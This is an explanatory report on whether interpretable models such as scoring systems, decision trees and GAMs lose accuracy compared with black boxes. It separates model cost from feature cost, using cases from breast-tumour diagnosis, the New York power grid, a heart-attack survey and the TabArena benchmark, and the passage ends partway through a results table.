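# How the accuracy cost of interpretable models depends on the form of their inputs

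## What is claimed about interpretable models, and for which inputs?

An interpretable model is a predictive model, such as a short decision tree, whose form is constrained so that people can follow how it reaches a prediction. A black box here means a model too complicated for a person to follow, usually a deep neural network. Many researchers believe that choosing an interpretable model means accepting more errors. Others, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, hold that this loss of accuracy is often avoidable. Whether it is depends largely on what the model receives as input.

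To predict whether a patient will have a stroke within the next year, a hospital can give a model a few named variables: age, blood pressure, number of earlier strokes, and whether the patient has heart failure. It can also give the model a brain scan, in the form of a grid of several hundred thousand brightness values. A doctor learns something about the risk from hearing that the patient is 81, but nothing from hearing that the pixel in row 212, column 90 has a brightness of 0.43.

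A feature is any variable that a model receives. A meaningful feature is one that a person can name and that helps to predict the outcome on its own, as age does here. Raw inputs are unprocessed measurements, such as pixels, sound samples or text tokens, that each carry little information alone. Systems that work on raw inputs usually first compute a set of numbers that are more useful for the task. These numbers are called a representation of the input, and the final model that turns them into a prediction is called the head.

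### Four kinds of model

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = σ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a scoring system of this type for the risk that a released prisoner is arrested again within three years. Its five lines include one point for two or more earlier arrests, one point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and minus one point for release at 40 or later. Someone released at 22 with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. The system is the formula above with b₀ = −1 and every weight equal to 1 or −1, and a judge could work it out on paper.

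A decision tree makes a prediction from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. If the person has more than three prior crimes, the tree predicts an arrest. If the person has three or fewer and is 26 or older, it predicts no arrest. For younger people with three or fewer, the prediction again depends on the number of prior crimes, and also on whether there is a juvenile record.

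A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight in logistic regression with a curve, so that p = σ(b₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …). Risk can then rise slowly with age up to 65 and steeply afterwards, and anyone can plot the curve for age. Some versions add a few terms that combine two variables. Rudin and Carlson's example is a medical score for stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), in which the points for age do not follow a straight line and no term combines two variables.

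A deep network also starts with weighted sums, but it computes many of them, passes each through a simple non-linear function (for instance, one that sets negative values to zero), and feeds the results into the next layer of weighted sums. After M layers it has a list of numbers h_M(x), and its output is f(x) = c₁h_M(x)₁ + c₂h_M(x)₂ + …. Rudin and Carlson point out that this last step has the same form as logistic regression. The network is therefore a linear model applied to a learned representation. The earlier layers make it hard to follow, because training sets their weights, sometimes millions of them, and nobody has decided what any entry of h_M(x) should stand for.

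Simple models can run on raw inputs. Rudin and Carlson show a logistic regression that tells handwritten zeros from handwritten ones, with one weight per pixel. The weights are positive in the middle of the frame, where a one has its ink, and negative to the left and right, where a zero has its sides. Plotting the weights as an image makes it obvious why the classifier works. Shifting the input image slightly makes the classifier useless, because the middle pixel is informative only if every digit sits in the same place. A tabular feature such as a person's age doesn't depend on position in this way.

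### Rudin's claim about structured data

Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. She writes that when the data are structured and the features are meaningful, "there is often no significant difference in performance" after preprocessing between complex classifiers (deep networks, boosted decision trees, random forests) and much simpler ones (logistic regression, decision lists).

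The claim covers only structured data, meaning rows and columns, so it excludes the brain scan. The features must also be naturally meaningful and represent the problem well, so a spreadsheet of pixel values would not count. Preprocessing is allowed, so the simple model may work on columns that an analyst has cleaned, recoded or built for it. The word "often" makes this a claim about frequency, so a single dataset cannot settle it, whether boosted trees win by a wide margin or only tie. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes application might need a complete black box, but reports that she has not met one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk. This is the long experience of one researcher, on problems where good columns existed or could be made.

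One of Rudin's main examples gives limited support to her claim because it compares one simple model with another. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and it uses more than 130 factors. A list of three if-then rules using age, sex and the number of past offences has similar true and false positive rates on data from Broward County, Florida. This is good evidence that using 130 factors adds little accuracy. But Rudin notes that COMPAS is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand and, judging by its documentation, it would probably count as interpretable if published. To compare simple models with complicated machine-learning models on the same task, she relies on other studies, which found them about equally accurate.

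She also gives a reason to distrust reports of large gaps. On structured data, changing an algorithm's settings can affect its accuracy more than switching to a different algorithm. Journals and conferences prefer papers that show a gain, so authors have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the baseline.

### The chart that came from no data

Part of Rudin's argument is an attack on a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which opened a programme on explainable AI in August 2016. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserts "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. The chart appears in the accompanying slides by the programme manager, David Gunning, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016).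 It plots about a dozen families of methods by accuracy and explainability.

Rudin objects that the figure was "not generated by any data" and that its axes have no units, though it looks like the result of running several algorithms on one dataset. She doubts that a fair experiment would produce that result, and it would not be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. She adds that one can always manufacture a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse.

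Rudin is right on the facts, though DARPA never presented the chart as a measurement. Gunning's slides label the explainability axis "notional". Three years later, Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, where they called it a notional graph and wrote only that there "seems to be" a tension. The programme also aimed to avoid the trade-off by funding methods that would be more explainable at the same accuracy. Rudin's criticism applies better to people who treated the chart as a finding.

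Her more fundamental complaint is about fixed datasets. In practice, she argues, analysts inspect a model, find faults in the data, repair them and train again, and an interpretable model makes the faults easier to find. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Understanding the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements, and the most accurate predictors were ultimately small models that used features built during this process.

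The belief that interpretability and accuracy conflict is older than DARPA's chart, and it persisted after Rudin's paper. The statistician Leo Breiman held that accuracy conflicts with simplicity, a view that is the subject of *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the existence of the trade-off as contentious, and *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) takes "a tension between interpretability and accuracy" for granted.

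### The further claim about raw data

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe two extremes of input data in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. At one extreme are tables in which each variable is meaningful by itself, such as age or the number of past strokes. They write that most algorithms reach similar accuracy on such tables, that logistic regression is often hard to beat, and that neural networks generally bring no advantage. At the other extreme are images, sound files and text, where a single pixel, bit or word is of no use alone. They grant that neural networks do best on these inputs.

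Rudin and colleagues state that interpretable neural networks suffice for images, with no loss of accuracy. For raw data, they argue, "the definition of interpretability changes". Sparsity, meaning the use of few variables, is a reasonable standard for a table but not for a photograph, because using only six pixels would not make an image classifier easier to understand. People want a visual explanation from an image model, and interpretable neural networks can give one. Some compare parts of the image with stored examples, and others predict named concepts as a step toward the answer.

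The claim about raw data needs different evidence from the claim about tables. To test the claim about tables, one trains a logistic regression and a boosted ensemble on the same columns and compares their errors. Nobody doubts that people can read a model made up of five lines of points. To test the claim about raw data, one compares an ordinary deep network with a modified one. Even if the two are equally accurate, somebody still has to show that people can follow the modified network, and how far down, because it has many layers of learned weights below the part that people look at. A tie between logistic regression and boosted trees on hospital records is therefore not evidence for the claim about raw data, and a perfectly readable bird classifier would not help a bank decide whether to use a short decision tree.

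Rudin's claim grew stronger between the two papers. In 2018 she wrote that "some forms of interpretability" could be built into vision models without a loss of accuracy. By 2021 she and her colleagues saw "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff" between accuracy and interpretability. Yet in the same survey they acknowledge that accuracy almost always falls as a model gets sparser, particularly when the model is extremely small. If "interpretable" means small enough to fit on an index card, then the survey itself supports a trade-off. They avoid this conclusion by refusing to equate interpretability with sparsity, which is defensible but leaves "interpretable" loosely defined.

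Attempts to measure interpretability objectively have not gone well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls such measurement "notoriously ambiguous" and mentions a set of criteria that ranked decision trees low. A figure for the accuracy lost by using interpretable models means little without a list of the models that counted as interpretable.

The boundary between the two kinds of data is not sharp either. In their guide to matching models with data, Rudin and colleagues recommend GAMs for large-scale medical records but also give medical records as an example of raw data.

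### What the cost consists of

The interpretability cost of a task is the extra error of the best interpretable model compared with the best unrestricted model. An earlier paper, *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019), proposed a formal measure of interpretability in order to quantify the accuracy lost by requiring it. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability exists only when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

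For the question of inputs it helps to divide the cost in two. Let X be the raw input, which in the stroke example means everything the hospital holds on the patient, scan included. Let φ(X) be the features computed or selected from it. Write R* for the lowest error that any model could achieve on a given input, and R_int for the lowest error of an interpretable model. Then

total cost = R_int(φ(X)) − R*(X) = [R_int(φ(X)) − R*(φ(X))] + [R*(φ(X)) − R*(X)].

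The first bracket is the model cost, the error added by using a simple model on the given features. The second is the feature cost, the error added because φ(X) omits information contained in X. This report adopts the split as a bookkeeping device that only subtracts R*(φ(X)) and adds it back.

As an invented example, suppose the best possible model with access to the scan and the full record is wrong about 10% of patients. The best possible model on five named variables is wrong about 16%, and the best short decision tree on those five is wrong about 17%. The model cost is then one percentage point and the feature cost is six. Someone who saw only the five variables would correctly report that interpretability barely reduces accuracy, while someone who compared the tree with a network trained on the scans would correctly report a large reduction.

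Neither part can be negative as defined. For the model cost, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give the reason: interpretable models are a subset of all models, and the best member of a subset cannot beat the best member of the whole. For the feature cost, Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, observe that transforming the input can only raise the lowest achievable error or leave it where it was. If the outcome depends on whether x is positive or negative, and the table records only the size of x, no model can recover the sign. A one-to-one recoding loses nothing. (Their analysis divides the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier in almost the same way.)

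The measured model cost can still be negative, because real models learn from limited data. Dziugaite and colleagues separate the error of the best model in a class from the further error of failing to find that model from the available sample. The best model in a small class is less accurate, but a learner is less likely to miss it by fitting noise. A logistic regression can therefore beat a neural network when there are few patients, even if the network would do better with a million.

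A benchmark on ready-made tables can estimate only the model cost, because every model receives the same features φ(X) and none has access to the original input X. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) gives a typical result. The best black box reached an AUROC of 0.917 and a GAM reached 0.900, where AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The gap of 0.017 is the model cost on those features. It does not show how well a model could have done with the measurements used to make the features, and adding more tables to the benchmark would not change that.

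The gains in the New York grid project came from better features, which lower the error that any model can achieve, including a black box. Rudin's story is therefore evidence that interpretable models help analysts improve the features, an advantage that would not show up when comparing models on a fixed set of features.

The formula counts only errors, so a low total accuracy cost is useful only if the features mean something to the people who use them. Rimanic and colleagues, for example, mention a transformation that replaces each input with its most probable label. This discards nearly all the information in the input but leaves the lowest achievable error unchanged. With that label as the only feature, the simplest possible head is as accurate as any model can be. Both accuracy costs are then zero, but nobody has learned how the scan led to the answer.

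## What makes an input a meaningful feature, and who makes it so?

A meaningful feature must have a name and some predictive power of its own. Variables in an ordinary medical table, such as blood pressure, have both, so the two requirements look like one. Many other inputs meet only one of them.

A pixel has a clear name, such as "row 212, column 90", but it usually predicts nothing on its own. Single pixels did help with the handwritten digits, but only because every digit sat in the same place. So whether a pixel predicts anything depends partly on how people prepared the data.

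Principal components have the opposite problem. A component may predict the outcome well, but it has no name. Principal component analysis replaces the columns of a table with new columns, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. The first new column varies as much as possible from row to row, and each later one varies as much as possible while staying uncorrelated with those before it. Keeping all the components loses no information, though some algorithms have more difficulty learning from the new columns. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patch of Colorado forest at an elevation of 3,179 metres, whose first principal component of −1.965 means nothing to a forester.

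Words are readable features, and some predict well by themselves, such as "excellent" in a film review. But "positive" in a patient's notes may describe a biopsy or the patient's mood, and "malignancy" also appears in "no sign of malignancy". A model with one weight per word has to give each word the same weight in every context.

A diagnosis code in a long medical record is harder to classify as meaningful or not. "Type 2 diabetes" has an agreed definition and predicts a good deal. But the code may appear dozens of times over twenty years of records, and what it implies depends on when it first appeared and what treatment followed. An analyst can reduce this history to a column, "ever diagnosed with diabetes", which is easy to understand but ignores the order of events. The evidence on how much accuracy such simplifications lose is mixed. Rudin cites reports that logistic regression did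 as well as deep networks on medical records. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, cites his own work on clinical time series, where linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent networks (which read a sequence step by step) only by giving up intelligible inputs.

How much arithmetic a feature takes is a poor guide to whether people will understand it. A debt ratio takes a calculation, but every loan officer knows what one is. Zytek and colleagues mention log(humidity), which takes a single operation but which few people can reason about. In *Xcyt*, Street describes an intermediate case, in which software squares the perimeter of a cell nucleus and divides by its area. A circle of any size scores 4π, or about 12.6, and every other shape scores higher. This makes sense as a measure of irregularity once somebody explains it, but the software's name for it, "compactness",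 is misleading because the most compact shape gets the lowest value.

A variable can also have a clear name and predict well but still be bad to rely on. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered these patients' risk.

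### Readable models need readable inputs

Lipton distinguishes several senses in which a model can be transparent. It is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. (His third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it reaches a unique solution.)

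Decomposability requires each input to be intelligible on its own. In a linear model, a weight describes how strongly a feature is associated with the outcome, but a reader learns nothing from that if the feature is "component 2". Even when the inputs are intelligible, the weights may not be. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

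Linear models are especially likely to need obscure inputs because they only add up weighted columns. If a patient's risk depends on how quickly the heart rate rose before it fell, an analyst has to build a column for that, whereas a deep network can learn something similar from the readings themselves. Lipton argues that linear models often match deep networks only with heavily hand-engineered features, while the networks take raw or lightly processed inputs that people can at least recognise. He concludes that choosing between them often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability.

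Lipton's conclusion is too strong under his own definition. Decomposability also covers parameters and calculations, and a deep network fails on both even if its inputs are easy to understand. But Lipton does show that a linear model can lose the property people choose it for. The accuracy costs defined earlier count only errors, so they do not include this loss.

Zytek and colleagues make the same argument from experience, and more strongly, writing that models are "only as interpretable as their features". Their main example is a tool that gives social workers a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse. The model is a linear regression with more than 400 features, all chosen by people and described in ordinary English. When the researchers showed social workers how much each feature contributed to a score, most of the confusion and distrust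 concerned the features, rather than the model or the type of explanation. One feature was described as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another lowered the risk score if both parents' dates of birth were missing, and one expert could not imagine that this "is protective".

With 400 terms, the regression would be hard to follow even if every feature were clear, so the example does not isolate the effect of the features. The MIT lecture *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* comes closer with a smaller model, a decision tree that predicts California house prices from principal components. Readers can follow its yes-or-no questions without learning what makes a house expensive. In a separate comparison on the same data, a model with automatically engineered features and a model with the original columns each explained about 85% of the variation in prices. The more obscure features did not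 improve accuracy there, although one dataset cannot show how often that happens.

### Different people need different features

Zytek and colleagues also reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only 30 defined the term, and seven of those counted a feature as interpretable if people had selected or engineered it, or if it resembled one that people had selected. The child-welfare features would have met that definition. Zytek and colleagues propose a longer list of properties, drawn from their projects in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, heart surgery and satellite monitoring.

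| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The feature correlates with the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| Model-compatible | The model accepts it without an error | A category recoded as numbers |
| Model-ready | It has the form that the developers used in training | Elevation rescaled to 0.784 |
| Readable | Users can tell what it refers to | "Age", but not "x12" |
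| Human-worded | It has the wording most natural to users | "The child has no siblings", but not "the child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | Users can reason about the quantity | Age, but not log(humidity) |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to believe that it relates to the outcome | Missing birth dates fail |
| Abstract concept | Experts combine several columns into a familiar idea | "Participation", from hours of video watched and homework attempts |
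| Trackable | Users can trace the value to the raw data | Average heart rate, shown with the original signal |
| Simulatable | Users could recompute the value | "Test grade over time" fails, because the formula is unclear |

"Meaningful" here concerns what users believe, which differs from Rudin's sense of the word. A feature can therefore be meaningful to users but have no predictive power.

Which properties matter depends on the user. Developers mostly want to see features in the form the model receives. People who make decisions with the model, or are affected by it, are more likely to need familiar quantities in familiar words. Sometimes they want the raw data. Security analysts looking for infected computers found the original network logs more useful than summaries such as the number of failed requests, because they had to investigate the specific web domains a machine had contacted.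 Surgical teams can have similar reasons to prefer a patient's pulse signal to its average. So experts may want to see inputs that are useless to a simple model.

Some obscurity costs nothing to remove. Developers often standardise a column x by subtracting its mean m and dividing by its standard deviation s. A linear model with weight w on the standardised column computes

w(x − m)/s = (w/s)x − wm/s,

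which is a linear model on the original column with a different weight and constant. The predictions are identical, and the user can read elevation in metres. Other changes do lose something. Zytek and colleagues suggest adding up referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse to give social workers a single total. If the model weights the three differently, the total no longer shows what the model used. The MIT lecture has a similar warning about abstract concepts such as "neighbourhood quality", which can hide important information.

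### Three descriptions of a breast tumour

A benchmark starts from a finished table, so the work that produced the columns is easy to overlook. That work is unusually well documented for a University of Wisconsin project in which the physician William Wolberg and his colleagues diagnosed breast lumps from fine-needle aspirates, small samples of cells drawn through a thin needle.

At first, a physician examined each sample under a microscope and graded nine characteristics from 1 to 10, including how uniform the cell nuclei were in size and how thick the clumps of cells were. Street reports in *Toward Automated Cancer Diagnosis* that a classifier using these grades correctly diagnosed about 98% of 256 cases over three years. It separated benign from malignant samples with a series of planes in the nine-dimensional space of grades. A higher grade already meant a higher chance of cancer, so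 the classifier was combining nine expert judgments. Street later wrote that visual grading is imprecise and varies widely between observers, so the 98% accuracy might not hold for a different grader.

The group then tried to replace the grades with measurements from a digital image. Street found that locating enough cells automatically was infeasible, so in his first system a user clicked near the centre of each nucleus. The program drew a circle there and let it deform into a "snake", a closed curve that settles on the edge of the nucleus by reducing an energy

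E = ∫ (αE_cont + βE_curv + γE_image) ds.

The three terms penalise unevenly spaced points, abnormal curvature, and weak contrast between the inside and the outside. Street based them on his knowledge that cell nuclei are roughly elliptical and darker than their surroundings. On 34 samples, three measurements (size, shape and texture) gave the correct diagnosis 88% of the time. However, he had first removed two awkward benign samples, and with so few cases, chance could have strongly affected the result. The table of features also left out clump thickness, which was present on the slide but which nobody can measure in a flat image.

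The larger version had 569 images. In *Nuclear feature extraction for breast tumor diagnosis*, Street, Wolberg and Mangasarian (1993) computed ten measurements for every outlined nucleus, then took the mean, largest value and standard error of each, giving 30 features per patient. Their best classifier was a single plane using three of these features: mean texture, largest area and largest "smoothness" (which, like compactness, is higher for rougher outlines). Its cross-validated accuracy was 97%. In *Computer-derived nuclear features distinguish malignant from benign breast cytology*, Wolberg, Street and colleagues reached 96.2% with logistic regression.

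Searching through many combinations of features can overstate the accuracy of the best one, but Street reports that this system was 97.6% accurate on the next 330 patients at the Wisconsin hospitals. It was 75% accurate on 56 samples from Vanderbilt University Hospital, which were roughly the hardest 7% of that hospital's cases. It missed several cancers there because Vanderbilt prepared its slides slightly differently, which changed the features' values even though their names were the same.

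These measurements required less expert judgement than the grades, but they still took a few minutes of a physician's time per patient. The physician chose a region of the slide where the nuclei were easy to tell apart, and someone outlined them. Later software found nuclei by matching elliptical templates, while the user decided when to stop the search and deleted incorrect outlines.

A classifier trained on the raw image would need no grades or outlines, but people would still have to stain and photograph each sample and establish the true diagnosis by biopsy or follow-up. In Street's first system, the image consisted of 242 × 256 pixels, or 61,952 brightness values, and a nucleus could lie anywhere among them. The Wisconsin papers give no accuracy for a classifier trained directly on the pixels, so the accuracy lost by using features instead is unknown. On the 330 Wisconsin patients, the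 loss was at most 2.4 percentage points, because the simple classifier was wrong on only 2.4% of them. On the Vanderbilt samples, where the error was 25%, a better reading of the slides might have helped much more.

Non-experts can also do this perceptual work. The MIT lecture describes Flock, a system that shows people two paintings, one by Monet and one by Sisley, and asks which is which and why. It groups their reasons, and people then turn each group into a question, such as whether the painting has flowers. Using the answers as features improved accuracy over raw data, machine-made features and human classification alone. A person or a machine still has to answer the questions for every new painting.

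### The New York power grid

Written records need the same kind of work, as Rudin's project on the New York grid shows. Columbia University and the power company Con Edison began the project in 2004, partly to predict fires and explosions in manholes. According to *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, by Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, the manhole predictions relied mainly on trouble tickets, the shorthand notes that dispatchers typed when something went wrong.

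The free text in each ticket was a much more reliable guide to how serious an event had been than the structured field for the type of trouble, even though that field looks like a ready-made meaningful feature. To use the text, the team had domain experts label tickets as serious or not, a job that language models could now do in part. The team also wrote software to extract further information and work out where each event had happened. The final models were mainly simple linear combinations of features.

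In a blind test, the team ranked the 27,212 manholes of the Bronx using data from before 2009. Eighteen of them had a serious event in 2009, and eight of these were in the top tenth of the list. A random ranking would have put about two there. Before the project, many Con Edison engineers had not thought such events were predictable.

Rudin's later figure of at most a 1% difference between algorithms fits the team's own account, which was that changing the technique often improved accuracy little compared with other steps or with formulating the problem differently. Some of those steps depended on people being able to read the model. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool that collects the database's information on a single manhole, which helped the team remove outliers and falsely predictive features. Before the tool, a case study of one manhole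 took days. The tool also let Con Edison's engineers see why the model had ranked a manhole where it did and judge for themselves roughly how vulnerable it was.

The algorithms behind the 1% figure all started from columns that people had already extracted from the tickets, so the figure does not measure the feature cost. Rudin and colleagues wrote that data processing may matter less as companies automate their data collection, and that algorithms designed for ranking could then have a substantial advantage.

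## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on meaningful features?

When every model gets the same prepared features, any accuracy an interpretable model loses is due to the model itself. Researchers have measured this loss many times, with results ranging from no loss to nearly three times the error. They used different tabular datasets and disagreed about which models count as interpretable.

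### Early comparisons

The best-known evidence is that a list of three rules matched the accuracy of COMPAS in Broward County. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A judge could apply these rules in a few seconds. But both models are simple, so the result doesn't show how the rules would compare with boosted trees or a neural network.

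In a broader test from medicine, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies. It measured differences in the logit of the AUROC, ln(A/(1 − A)). Among the 145 comparisons it judged to have a low risk of bias, the average difference was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.18). Among the other 137, machine learning was ahead by 0.34, which would raise a logistic regression's AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of the reported benefit of machine learning therefore came from the weaker comparisons.

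The result is less precise than it looks. Around 0.75, the interval for the sounder comparisons runs from about 0.71 to 0.78, so there could still be a real advantage of 0.02. The typical study was also small, with a median of 1,250 patients and eight outcome events per candidate variable, which gives a flexible model little to learn from. The review also counted single classification trees as machine learning, though people can often read them, so it compared an old statistical method with newer ones rather than readable models with unreadable ones.

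### Heart-attack history in 442,067 people

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems. It used the 2022 round of a US telephone health survey, and the task was to identify respondents who reported ever having had a heart attack. Of 442,067 people, 25,108 (5.68%) reported one.

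The ten trained models included two logistic regressions (one with smooth curves for some variables), a random forest, three kinds of boosted trees and an ordinary neural network. The main interpretable model was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. An EBM can also include terms for pairs of variables.

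The last two were tabular foundation models, TabPFN v2 and TabICL. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a very large number of tables, often synthetic ones. It takes in the labelled rows of a new table together with the rows that need predictions, and predicts without changing its weights. TabICL received all 265,240 training rows. TabPFN v2 could not take that many, so it used eight samples of 10,000 rows.

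Bin Tareaf and colleagues ran all ten models on several sets of survey questions, with five random splits of the data each time. These are the average AUROCs for four of the models, and the spread across all ten:

| Model | All 39 features | 37 features | 36 features | 15 self-reported features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8326 | 0.8192 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8354 | 0.8225 |
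| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8362 | 0.8224 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8359 | 0.8222 |
| Best minus worst of all ten | 0.0028 | 0.0045 | 0.0053 | 0.0047 |

On 37 features, interpretable models lose almost no accuracy. Given 1,000 random pairs of people, each with one person who has had a heart attack and one who hasn't, TabICL would rank about 844 pairs correctly, the EBM 843 and logistic regression 840 or 841. Before running the tests, the researchers decided to ignore differences of up to 0.005, or 5 pairs in 1,000. The EBM was within that margin of every other model on every set of features.

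The EBM and TabICL also tied on the next year's data. When the 2022 models were applied, unaltered, to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, using the 34 questions common to both surveys, the EBM scored 0.8395 and TabICL 0.8411.

AUROC can make models look alike when the outcome is rare. The area under the precision–recall curve is a useful second measure because it gives more weight to how many of the people a model flags are true cases. Random guessing would score about 0.057 here. On 37 features, the EBM scored 0.263, TabICL 0.265, CatBoost 0.266 and logistic regression 0.260. The models rank in much the same order as on AUROC, and the gaps are still small.

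Removing two of the 39 features lowered the AUROC of all ten models by between 0.049 and 0.051, far more than any choice of model did. The two features were an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and whether the person had ever had a chest CT scan. People often get such diagnoses and scans during or after treatment for a heart attack, so a model that uses them is partly detecting heart attacks that have already been diagnosed, a problem called target leakage. Published models on this survey typically have an AUROC of about 0.89, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues reproduced that figure with every type of model as long as they kept the two features.

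The choice of features changed the result about eleven times as much as the choice of model. That comparison slightly overstates the effect of the features, because the 0.05 was never real predictive ability. The other columns of the table give a fairer comparison. Removing previous stroke as a feature, though it is a legitimate risk factor, lowered the result by between 0.0075 and 0.0086, and cutting the 37 features to 15 that people can report without a clinician lowered it by about 0.02. Both losses are larger than the whole spread between models.

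The EBM's readable form helped explain why it was less fair to women, but wasn't needed to make it fairer. With a single threshold for everyone, the EBM caught 89.0% of the heart attacks among men and 75.4% among women, and boosted trees had almost the same gap. The researchers cut the EBM's gap to about one percentage point by editing its curves for sex and adjusting its constant for each group. Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked equally well, and can also be done with a black box. The EBM's pairwise terms did help show where the gap came from, because they showed how sex interacted with age, general health and smoking.

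This survey probably suits simple models because most of its questions, such as "do you smoke?", have yes-or-no answers or a few broad categories, which leave little fine structure for a network to find. Noise in the outcome could also produce the tie between the simple models and the network. The heart attacks in the survey are ones that respondents had already survived and knew about. This makes predictions easy to score but limits their use, since a cardiologist would want to predict the next heart attack.

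### A benchmark of 51 tables

The best evidence from many datasets comes from the *TabArena* benchmark. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected its 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 in earlier benchmarks. They excluded duplicates, tables with fewer than 500 training rows, artificial data, and images or sound converted into columns. They did not exclude any dataset for being too easy, whereas the 2022 comparison of trees and networks by Grinsztajn and colleagues left out datasets that logistic regression nearly solves.

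The comparison was fair to the EBM. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search, and the benchmark tried 200 random configurations in addition to the default. The EBM also had some extra time, because its training runs did not stop at the one-hour limit that applied to other models.

Erickson and colleagues ranked models by Elo rating, a system from chess. Each table is a match between every pair of models, and the model with the lower error wins. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of matches that A wins is

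1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The ratings are scaled so that a random forest with default settings scores 1000. The best model, a neural network called RealMLP, scored 1569 after tuning and averaging several configurations. The EBM scored 1292 with the same treatment. The 277-point difference gives the EBM an expected win rate of 17% against RealMLP, or about nine tables out of 51. Linear and logistic regression scored 919, which gives them an expected win rate of about 2% against RealMLP.

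This difference in Elo ratings does not show how large the accuracy gap is, because Elo counts a win the same whatever the margin. If the heart-attack survey had been one of the tables, TabICL's lead of 0.001 over the EBM would have counted as a full win.

TabArena has another measure, called improvability, that does depend on the size of the gap. It is the percentage by which the best model on a table has a lower error than the model in question:

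improvability = 100% × (error − lowest error) / error.

The error is 1 − AUROC for two-class problems, log loss for problems with more classes, and root-mean-square error for numerical predictions. Averaged over the 51 tables, improvability was 6.4% for RealMLP and 14.4% for the EBM. If these averages described one typical table, the EBM's error would be about 9% higher than RealMLP's (0.936/0.856 = 1.09). For example, if RealMLP had an AUROC of 0.85, the EBM would have about 0.836. The same calculation gives linear models about 35% more error than RealMLP.

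Two models can have similar ratings but different improvability. With default settings, the EBM has a rating of 1202 and LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree program, has 1206, so each should win about half the time. But the EBM's improvability is 16.0% and LightGBM's is 13.3%, which means the EBM loses by more when it loses.

That comparison also helps explain why people who used boosted trees without much tuning saw little reason to prefer them. The default EBM comfortably beats a default random forest, but it falls far behind carefully tuned and averaged models.

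Averages hide how much the results vary from table to table. The ten tables below show that range and are not a random sample. All three models are tuned and averaged. Scores below 1 are AUROCs (higher is better), and the others are root-mean-square errors (lower is better).

| What the model predicts | Rows | Linear | EBM | RealMLP | EBM's error relative to RealMLP's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.836 | −2% |
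| Medical insurance costs | 1,338 | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,535 | −1% |
| Food delivery time | 45,451 | 8.27 | 7.41 | 7.41 | 0% |
| Serious credit trouble | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.866 | +1% |
| Credit-card default | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.786 | +1% |
| Bank customer leaving | 10,000 | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.871 | +5% |
| Employee's access rights at Amazon | 32,769 | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.864 | +16% |
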